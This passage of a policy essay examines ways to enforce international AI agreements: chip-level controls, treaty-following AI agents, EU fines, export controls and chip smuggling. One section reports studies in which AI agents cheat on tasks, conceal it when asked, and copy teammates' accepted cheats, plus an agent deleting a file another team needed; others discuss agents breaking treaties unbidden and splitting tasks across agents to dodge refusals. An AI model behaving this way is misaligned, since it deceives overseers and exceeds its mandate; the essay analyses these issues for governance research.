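With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%, the agreement holds if *q* is below 74%. When chips only provide proof, a rival that detects cheating can start racing immediately, so *q* stays fairly close to 50%. Enforcing the rules through chips raises *q*, because a state that has secretly learned to disable the enforcement can race ahead while its rival's chips are still locked.

The result is sensitive to the assumed payoffs. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, *q* has to be below 56% instead of 74%. The calculation also favors the agreement by treating second place as no better than a catastrophe. If losing the race were worth half as much as the status quo, the 74% limit would fall to 61%. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that a verification-based agreement could collapse very quickly, because both sides would have plenty of unrestricted chips ready to use.

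Still, their conclusion weakens the case for rules that enforce themselves. In the version they consider more stable, other states still have to punish a violator, and the hardware mainly provides better evidence.

### Licences that lapse, and who holds the keys

The rules on a chip would need regular changes as AI developed, and an owner who disliked a new rule could decline to install it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore make each version expire. The first versions might last a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly, and later ones perhaps three months. The device would lock down if its owner hadn't installed a new version before the old one expired.

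Major states or groups of states would act as "approvers". The manufacturer would put their public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly, and every approver would have to sign a change to the rules. This protects each approver from rules aimed at its own industry, but the rules can only be as strict as the most relaxed approver will accept. If a large majority could change the rules instead, it could, for example, slow down a type of chip that one country relies on, so the major powers would probably insist on a veto.

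If each approver could veto new rules and the current rules had an expiry date, one approver could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign anything. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the current rules. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. One possible remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions, but the details need more research.

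An operating licence is a more targeted tool: a signed permission for one particular chip, typically from the government of the country where the chip is supposed to be. The chip stops working when the licence runs out. If a government claimed that a shipment of chips had gone missing, other states could ask it to prove that it had stopped renewing the licences for those chips. Licensing would also give the issuing government considerable power over chip owners. To limit that power, Aarne and Petrie propose letting a chip run on a licence from any one of several major states, so that an owner would lose access only if all of them agreed.

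### Hidden back doors and chips already sold

Governments already worry about this kind of control. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches" and argued publicly against adding them. An operating licence is also a kill switch, even if several governments have agreed on how to use it.

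Aarne and Petrie take the fear of back doors seriously, citing long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose that rival states design the mechanism together, in the open, and justify every choice to each other. If that fails, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. The blocs could also put one's enclosure inside the other's. Doubling up might raise the extra cost from about 5% of the chip's price to 10%, which buyers could probably afford.

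They would also have an international body take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With only ten compromised chips, the chance would be about 1%. A secret training run needs many chips, so sampling offers some protection against it. Sampling offers less protection against the theft of a powerful model, which might take only one compromised chip.

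These measures would make hidden control much harder but would do little about open control. A state that needed other governments' signatures to keep its chips running could lose the use of them in any serious dispute with those governments. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback that would let expired chips still do small-scale computing, though they expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions. Small-scale computing would also not be enough for frontier research, which a major power would most want to protect.

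Nobody can add a sealed enclosure remotely to chips that have already been sold, so proponents would register and monitor the large stocks and wait for them to become obsolete. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, the old chips would make up an eighth of it after three years. But they would still exist, and if the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, they could after three years do training that would once have taken 27 times as many chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that some old computing power will escape control, but they expect the main danger to remain the most powerful models, which need large numbers of the newest chips.

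### What engineers have built so far

Some of the parts already exist. Aarne and Petrie point to three open-source projects that a flexHEG could use. seL4 is the core of an operating system, and its developers have proved mathematically that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. OpenTitan is a security chip that went into production in 2025. Caliptra, backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a design for the part of a data-centre chip that checks the chip's firmware. Nvidia's H100 can produce signed statements about its identity and firmware, and in December 2025 the company said it had built optional software to estimate where a chip is.

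Attackers have made progress too. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret attestation keys from up-to-date server processors, and showed that the same technique could undermine the protected mode on Nvidia's AI chips. Such attacks require physical access to the machine, so chip companies tend to dismiss them, but a government that wants to cheat has that access to every machine in its own data centres.

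The sealed enclosure is supposed to stop such attacks, but it is the least mature part of the design. Aarne and Petrie note that physical defences are much less established than cryptography, and that engineers can't prove them correct as they can with software. Existing commercial products would probably not be secure enough, since they were designed to resist less well-funded and less determined attackers. A hostile government would therefore still have reason to doubt a statement signed by a chip.

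### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

Even a perfect chip couldn't enforce many of the rules governments care about. It can count operations, but as Aarne and Petrie point out, it would struggle to tell whether a drone was dropping packages or bombs. Some lawyers want to build rules about conduct into the AI agent instead. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty.

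The article mainly concerns "henchmen", agents that serve their government loyally and ignore the law. A human official who receives an illegal order may object on moral grounds, leak it to a newspaper or worry about prosecution. An agent without these restraints is more likely to obey, and it might even break a treaty without an order if it judged that this would help its government. Foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether a violation had been ordered, and would often assume that it had. A state that intended to keep its word could therefore struggle to convince anyone, unless it could show that its agents were unable to act this way.

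A treaty-following agent would treat the treaty as a fixed limit on the goals it accepts and the methods it uses. Before acting, it would look for provisions that might apply, work out what they mean, estimate the chance that the action is a breach, and refuse if that chance is above a level set in advance. Its compliance would not depend on fear of a penalty, because an agent that weighed the likely sanctions against the benefit to its government would break the treaty whenever the benefit was larger.

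The agent could interpret a provision using the standard rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still unclear or the result is absurd, Article 32 allows the interpreter to consult the negotiating records.

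Suppose two neighbouring states agree that their AI agents will not "attack or prepare to attack" the electricity networks listed in an annex. The aim, stated in the preamble, is to keep power supplies out of any future conflict. An intelligence officer in one state then tells an AI agent to break into the control system of the other's largest grid operator, map it, and leave a hidden way back in, without switching anything off.

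The agent finds the operator in the annex. Gaining hidden access would damage nothing, so it is arguably not an "attack" in the ordinary sense. "Prepare to attack" is a closer fit, although the officer could say that the aim is only to gather intelligence. But the treaty is meant to protect power supplies, and allowing permanent hidden access to them would largely defeat that purpose. If the treaty requires refusal whenever the chance of a breach is above 10%, and the agent puts it at 80%, the agent must refuse. It could offer to search its own country's grid for the same weaknesses.

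The officer could try again by splitting the job among several agents. One would list the operator's equipment from public documents, another would look for flaws in that equipment, and a third would write software to exploit them. Each agent might accept its request, taken on its own. But an agent that refused everything that could contribute to a breach would be useless for ordinary defensive work.

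### Ambiguous treaties and partisan readings

AI models have become fairly good at legal argument. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading student contest in international law, received average to superior scores and sometimes nearly perfect ones. The judges found them well organised but weaker on legal substance. The article also discusses experiments by the law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary law but didn't follow that method, relying instead on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profits. An agent's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it followed the Vienna rules.

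States might not need that evidence. They could test the agents on many cases until all parties accepted the answers, much as people assess a human judge by the consistency of the rulings. This approach is reasonable for situations that resemble the test cases, but treaties tend to cause trouble in situations nobody expected.

States would probably also want their agents to interpret a treaty at least somewhat like a government lawyer, who looks for a defensible reading that suits the government, rather than like a neutral judge, who looks for the best reading. Two countries' agents could then follow different rules under the same text, and each country would think the other was cheating.

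Longer, more detailed treaties would help, and agents could handle the length more easily than diplomats can. The Vienna Convention also lets parties give a term a special meaning, so they could write their own rules of interpretation and appoint an arbitral body whose rulings on disputed points agents would have to follow. Such a body seems nearly essential for any treaty that touches on national security, because otherwise each state's agents would decide whether that state was in the right. The body could also keep an authenticated archive of rulings and state practice, which would make it harder for a government to mislead agents by flooding the internet with false accounts of how states apply the treaty.

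The chip proposals have a similar problem with ambiguity and fewer ways to resolve it. A rule that runs entirely on the chip can use only technical data to determine whether a computation is dangerous, but the danger often depends on what someone does with the result. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which chips block a few clearly defined types of training and states share safety test results for the rest.

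### When an agent breaks the treaty anyway

If the agent in the example broke into the grid, the victim would want to hold the state responsible. The usual guide to state responsibility is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Courts widely accept them as a statement of the law, though they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for what its organs do, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for what people or groups do on its instructions or under its control, and for conduct it later adopts as its own.

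*Treaty-Following AI* argues that these rules can cover AI agents without making them legal persons. The state instructs the agent, supplies the computing power it runs on and can switch it off, which is more control than a government has over most militias. Making agents legal persons under international law could leave the state less clearly responsible for them, because it would separate them from the state.

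The main legal obstacle is the Commission's commentary, which says that an act of a state "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group". Some lawyers conclude that an agent's own acts don't count under current law. The article argues that a person nearly always deploys and instructs the agent, and that this may be enough human involvement. The treaty could avoid this dispute with a clause that makes each party responsible for every agent it deploys. The clause would also stop a clever agent from reasoning that the treaty binds only states and so does not apply to it.

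Even if responsibility were clear, the victim would still have to find out whose agent it was, and attributing cyberattacks is already difficult. The proposal also focuses on agents that states deploy. A treaty limited to those would not have covered OpenAI's agents in the July break-in. To cover companies' agents, the parties would have to pass domestic laws requiring companies to build in the same limits.

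### Whether current models keep to rules

All this depends on agents doing what their designers intended, and current models vary widely in how often they do. Security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

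The nearly eightyfold gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But at a rate of 0.8%, a government whose agents carried out 10,000 such tasks a day would still have about 80 violations a day. Treaty breaches could be much rarer or more common, because Gray Swan's agents were taking shortcuts at work and had no treaty to follow.

An experiment at the security company Dreadnode comes closer, because the models received an explicit rule. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no rule against cheating, they cheated 33.0% of the time. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, which reduced the rate to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one version of the rule than with no rule. A written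 rule with a penalty helps, but an 8.5% violation rate is far too high for a ban on attacking power grids.

Cheating can also spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. If treaty breaches spread in the same way, one agent's violation could become common practice in a ministry long before any council ruled on it.

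Asking the agents what they did would not be a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Waiting may not help regulators either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

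*Treaty-Following AI* accepts that today's agents are too brittle to follow treaties reliably, and its proposal is meant for more capable ones. Developers could also train a model to follow a treaty, which would instill it more thoroughly than a line of instructions can. But an agent that is better at legal reasoning is also better at constructing a plausible excuse for breaking a treaty, and human lawyers may not be able to spot the flaw.

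### Agents without the constraint

A government could also use treaty-following agents in its foreign ministry and secretly give its intelligence service ordinary ones. A treaty that covered every agent the state deploys would forbid this. The article suggests that the parties could also publish the instructions their agents run on, but this would do little to prove compliance unless outsiders could confirm that the agents use those instructions.

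Attestation could provide that confirmation if a chip signed a statement of which model it was running and with what instructions. The proposal for agents therefore depends largely on the proposal for chips and shares its weaknesses. Running an agent takes far fewer chips than training one, so a government that wanted to cheat could use a modest stock of older chips bought before the mechanism existed. Little would then deter it except what other countries would do if they found out.

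## The case for penalties through markets and chip supply

A developer of frontier models needs customers and chips. A country that controls enough of either can punish a breach by refusing to trade, without winning a vote in an international council or sending inspectors into a rival's data centres. Supporters favour this approach mainly because governments can start now, under existing laws, and let other countries join later.

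Refusing to trade also shifts the burden of proof to the seller. Under the treaty drafts, inspectors would have to show that a suspect broke a limit. A country that controls access to its market can demand evidence of compliance first and turn away any seller that doesn't provide it.

This pressure is limited because a company can leave the market. For example, a developer with €40 billion in annual worldwide sales, a 25% profit margin and a fifth of its sales in Europe would lose €2 billion in profit a year by leaving, so it would rather leave than follow a European rule that cost more. For a country with 1% of the company's sales, the limit is €100 million a year.

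### Fines for selling in Europe

The EU's AI Act is the most developed scheme of this kind. Its rules on general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks, like those behind ChatGPT) bind any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Most of these companies must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The Act exempts military uses.

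The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The imaginary developer would face up to €1.2 billion, and it couldn't reduce that by booking its European sales elsewhere. For uses of AI that the Act bans outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, the maximum rises to 7% or €35 million.

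The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can escalate to a fine in stages. It can request documents, test the model, and then order the company to fix a problem or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, withholding documents, refusing access to the model or ignoring an order. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

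Even if the Commission imposed the maximum fine every year, the imaginary developer would lose less by paying €1.2 billion than by giving up €2 billion in profit. An order to withdraw its models could cost it the whole €2 billion, so such an order is probably the more serious threat.

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, took effect six days before the Commission's new powers and did not delay them. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned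 apps that create fake nude images of people.

Enforcement has started slowly, and the steps known so far stop well short of a fine. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the Act. The Commission was still working on the procedure for fines that month. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would restart the five-year time limit for a fine whenever the AI Office took one of six investigative steps, up to a total of ten years.

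Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the whole model evaluation unit at 36 people. METR's investigation of the July break-in took three people six days on site, so a unit of 36 could manage several such investigations each year but could not supervise every frontier developer continuously.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

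Fines for breaking European market rules put little pressure on a developer that never sells in Europe, quite apart from the difficulty of collecting them abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes putting pressure on the developer's government instead. A new International AI Organization would audit whole countries and certify those that regulate AI properly.

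Suppose a country licenses its developers on paper but never checks what they do. The auditors would compare its laws with an agreed minimum standard, look at whether its regulator can enforce them, and refuse to certify the country. Members would stop importing products that had the country's AI anywhere in their supply chain. A phone maker in a certified country that relied on the uncertified country's voice recognition would have to replace it or lose those markets. Members could also stop exporting chips and AI models to the uncertified country. These penalties would hurt its careful developers along with the careless ones, but would give the careful ones a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator.

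Sanctions usually suffer from free-riding, since each government would rather leave it to the others to punish a violator. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate, so members would enforce the bans by default and would have to coordinate to avoid doing so. However, a scheme this strict is harder to start, and if one or two of the largest markets left, the others might well stop enforcing the bans too.

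The standard might require governments to license AI companies, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and models trained with compute above a set threshold. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ FLOP as an example, and Scher and colleagues would ban training above that same level. Certification is much less restrictive than a ban, so it is easier to accept. Small countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them. However, certification would cover only civilian AI, so a government could move a risky project into its defence ministry.

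Trager and colleagues also accept that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods. Countries also haven't agreed on what to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 define general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. The other 15 use a written description or the kind of content the model produces. Almost all of the 20 cover the same four functions in similar terms, which is a start, but auditors would have to settle which models two countries' regulators are both supposed to regulate before comparing those regulators.

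### The money-laundering precedent

Trager and colleagues borrow partly from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is not based on a treaty. Its members agree on standards, and assessors from other countries review how well each country meets them. If a country does badly, the FATF can put it on a "grey list" and give it a plan of reforms to complete. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and can ask members to take countermeasures against those countries.

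Although the grey list carries no mandatory sanctions, banks still penalise listed countries by asking more questions, delaying payments or dropping customers there, because their own supervisors may fine them for handling dirty money. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. But the effect of listing is hard to separate from the other economic troubles that listed countries often have, and Balakina and colleagues (2017) found no average effect of earlier blacklisting on international bank flows.

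The evidence on compliance is better. By late 2024 the FATF had publicly listed more than 100 countries and territories, and over 80 of them had made enough reforms to come off. Pakistan completed 34 reforms between 2018 and 2022 to get off the grey list. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing made countries more likely to outlaw terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard. But the FATF's own review in 2022 found that although 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, many were not using them effectively. Iran and North Korea have also stayed on the black list for years. Both were already largely cut off from Western banks, so they had less to lose.

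An AI list would need an equivalent of the banks. Most international payments pass through a few currencies and a small number of large banks, all of which answer to supervisors. But a company can buy access to an AI model with a credit card and an internet connection, and the supplier may not know or care which countries are on a list. The market for advanced chips is much more like banking in this respect.

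### Withholding chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips each depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The essential chip companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that a small group of such countries could run, modelled on the treaty that restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without international safeguards.

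Members would begin by giving each advanced chip a unique ID and recording its owners in a registry. At first, the registry would need reports from only six companies. Members would then hold the last recorded owner responsible for any missing chip and audit a random sample. In a third phase, they would require security features in the chips. They would wait until the fourth phase to withhold chips from countries that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. A country that came into compliance could start buying again.

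The penalty works because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a developer without them soon falls behind. Belfield's argument holds for developers who want to stay at the frontier, but it is weaker for a developer that only wants to reach a fixed level of dangerous capability, because reaching that level takes less compute every year.

### American controls on chips and models

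The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, mainly to hold back a military and economic rival. Its export controls (laws that require permission to sell or supply a technology abroad) depend on the buyer as well as the destination. In May 2026 guidance, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) told exporters to seek licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips are going to another country.

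The policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have created a worldwide licensing system, and four months later the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. In December 2025 the Trump administration began to allow sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100. The conditions, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, include screening customers and having an independent laboratory test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

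Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could usually rent one abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how a rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, counted across all the data centres an operator runs as one linked system. At a realistic training speed, 760 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over five weeks, so a Chinese customer can still do a fair amount of training without triggering the rule.

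Suppose a data centre in Malaysia was already renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company when the rule came in. Its owner has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence for that service or "face future export restrictions". If the owner ignores the deadline, American officials can refuse permission for its next order of chips, without having to enter the building or sue in a Malaysian court. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling.

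The US government has also used export controls against an American developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the intervention as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

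The order shows how quickly a government can take a frontier model off the market. Of the measures in the treaty drafts, only a military strike would be as fast. But without a published standard, a developer can't know what would get its next model withdrawn or what it would have to do to get the model back on the market. A withdrawal then works as a general warning to keep officials happy rather than as enforcement of an agreed protocol.

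### How many chips get through

Chip smuggling now looks substantial, though most assessments considered it relatively small when Belfield was writing in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's total.

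These are estimates of hidden activity, but different kinds of evidence are consistent with them. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought others as part of larger contracts. These cases total only about $15 million, but they include only purchases and shipments that could be traced in public records.

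Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Chinese firms, shows how hard chips are to track. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion. Grunewald reports that Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them when it audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The kind of registry Belfield proposes would at least have recorded where the chips were supposed to be.

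Chip controls can limit a country's computing power even when some chips get through. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 20 million from the leading chip designers worldwide. China would probably have a larger share if its companies could buy freely. China is also an unusually difficult target because it has rich buyers, its own chip industry and many trading partners nearby. A smaller country that broke an AI agreement would find it much harder to replace the chips it could no longer buy.

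### Substitutes

A country that loses access to chips has a strong reason to make its own. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how American officials repeatedly underestimated Chinese workarounds. Developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made processor than American export controls were meant to allow. If each use of the penalty speeds up the search for substitutes, the penalty will be weaker the next time.

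Defenders can reply that substitution is slow. The American think tank IFP estimates that the rule on H200s could allow up to one million chips into China, giving its AI laboratories about four times as much computing power as Chinese factories could supply this year. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have arrived, so the rule hasn't closed that gap. The defenders' argument holds for a few years, but not for an agreement that has to last for decades.

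A penalty that a country can end by following the rules should also create less pressure to build alternatives than a permanent ban. New chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars, which is hard to justify if compliance would reopen the market within a year. This counts in favour of Belfield's agreement and against the controls in force, which depend on where a developer has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer can't end them by adopting safety measures. But a government whose supply has been cut off once may want its own factories whatever the rules are.

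A milder way companies can respond to market rules is to hold products back. In 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its new Llama models that handle images, citing uncertainty about regulation there. Withholding a model protects Europeans from it only if they can't get it another way, and a model that anyone can download elsewhere will soon reach the EU.

### Rule enforcement or rivalry

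China's government sees the chip controls as an attempt to hold the country back, and it is mostly right. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as protecting American national security and stopping companies from evading existing restrictions. The rule applies regardless of how carefully a Chinese customer tests its models. It also exempts most American-owned data centres in the five newly restricted countries from licensing, which gives them an advantage over local competitors.

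The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that allowing H200 sales to China creates ambiguity and makes enforcement harder. If an administration can end a penalty because it wants more exports, even while the breach continues, other countries will treat the penalty as a bargaining chip.

Belfield answers that the Secure Chips Agreement would let China earn access to chips. That was a clear improvement in 2024, when the export controls offered no way to do so. China can now buy H200s without accepting any safety rules, so Washington would have to take some access away before it could offer it as a reward. Beijing would be unlikely to see that as neutral enforcement.

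It would help if the countries imposing penalties were visibly subject to them. The AI Act applies to European developers as well as American and Chinese ones. The FATF put two of its own members on its grey list, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But it has never listed the United States, even though a 2016 review failed the country on identifying the real owners of companies. An AI organisation would probably be just as lenient with its most powerful members, which are the ones with the frontier developers.

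### What small countries can do

Most countries are much too small to make a frontier developer comply on their own. If a safety rule would cost the imaginary developer €300 million a year, the company would leave a country where it makes €100 million in profit. If twenty such countries adopted the same rule, they would together be worth €2 billion, as much as the EU in the earlier example, and the company would stay. They would first have to agree on the rule, which the twenty middle powers have not yet done.

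A single country can sometimes make an AI company change its product by restricting access to its market, if complying costs the company little. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data and an age check. OpenAI could make those changes without slowing its research, whereas a limit on training would cost it far more than Italy's business is worth.

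Small countries can also be targets. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025 under pressure from Washington, and later stopped a $12.2 million shipment of servers falsely labelled as electrical components. Days before the November rule came out, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). The prospect of losing chips was enough to scare investors, which is strong evidence that supply gives Washington power over third countries. But Malaysia still ended up among the five restricted countries. Washington had some reason to want more, since the shipment Malaysia stopped was worth less than half a percent of the gap in the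 trade figures, but other governments may conclude that Malaysia gained little by cooperating.

A small country is in a far stronger position if it controls a scarce input. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, but one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government can therefore penalise a country that breaks an AI agreement more severely by refusing an export licence than most larger countries could by closing their markets.

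## The case against binding international penalties

The governments best placed to withhold chips or market access have shown little interest in international penalties. The US administration opposes international regulation of AI outright. China's government wants more international cooperation but hasn't proposed penalties. Some technologists and policy analysts also expect binding penalties to do more harm than good. Few of these opponents deny that AI can be dangerous, so they need an alternative.

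### The American position

On 19 November 2026 President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI is "almost completely good" but has some bad elements that need careful managing. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he then said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports the word as "robust". The difference matters because a president who opposes only globalist regulation could still accept strict American rules. His earlier remarks don't settle it. In September he promised that Washington wouldn't limit AI development or support calls for guardrails, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

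His main reason is competition. He describes AI as a race with China that one side will win and the other will lose, and he told reporters that he hadn't wanted to do anything with Beijing "because we're leading". Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, defended national sovereignty instead. At the UN in September 2025, he rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

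The administration does make limited deals with Beijing. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping went further on the day of the Shenzhen speech and agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. That report comes from a news aggregator and doesn't explain what the guardrails are. If the report is right, Trump objects less to agreements than to an outside body with power over American companies.

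### What China's texts contain

Xi made China's fullest recent statement in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" to be set up soon, with an important role for the UN. He wanted laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. He made the same point about human control in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). None of the four proposals in the July speech mentions binding international rules or penalties. If "consensus-based" has its usual diplomatic meaning, any major country could block a rule it disliked.

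Xi's speech doesn't mention sovereignty in those proposals either, but China's earlier texts do. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists respect for sovereignty among its principles. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China asked AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It also opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions that the UN hasn't authorised. China (2025) resubmitted the initiative to a UN commission in November 2025.

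China therefore rejects penalties like the American chip controls. The texts do not rule out penalties that the Security Council approves, but China can veto those.

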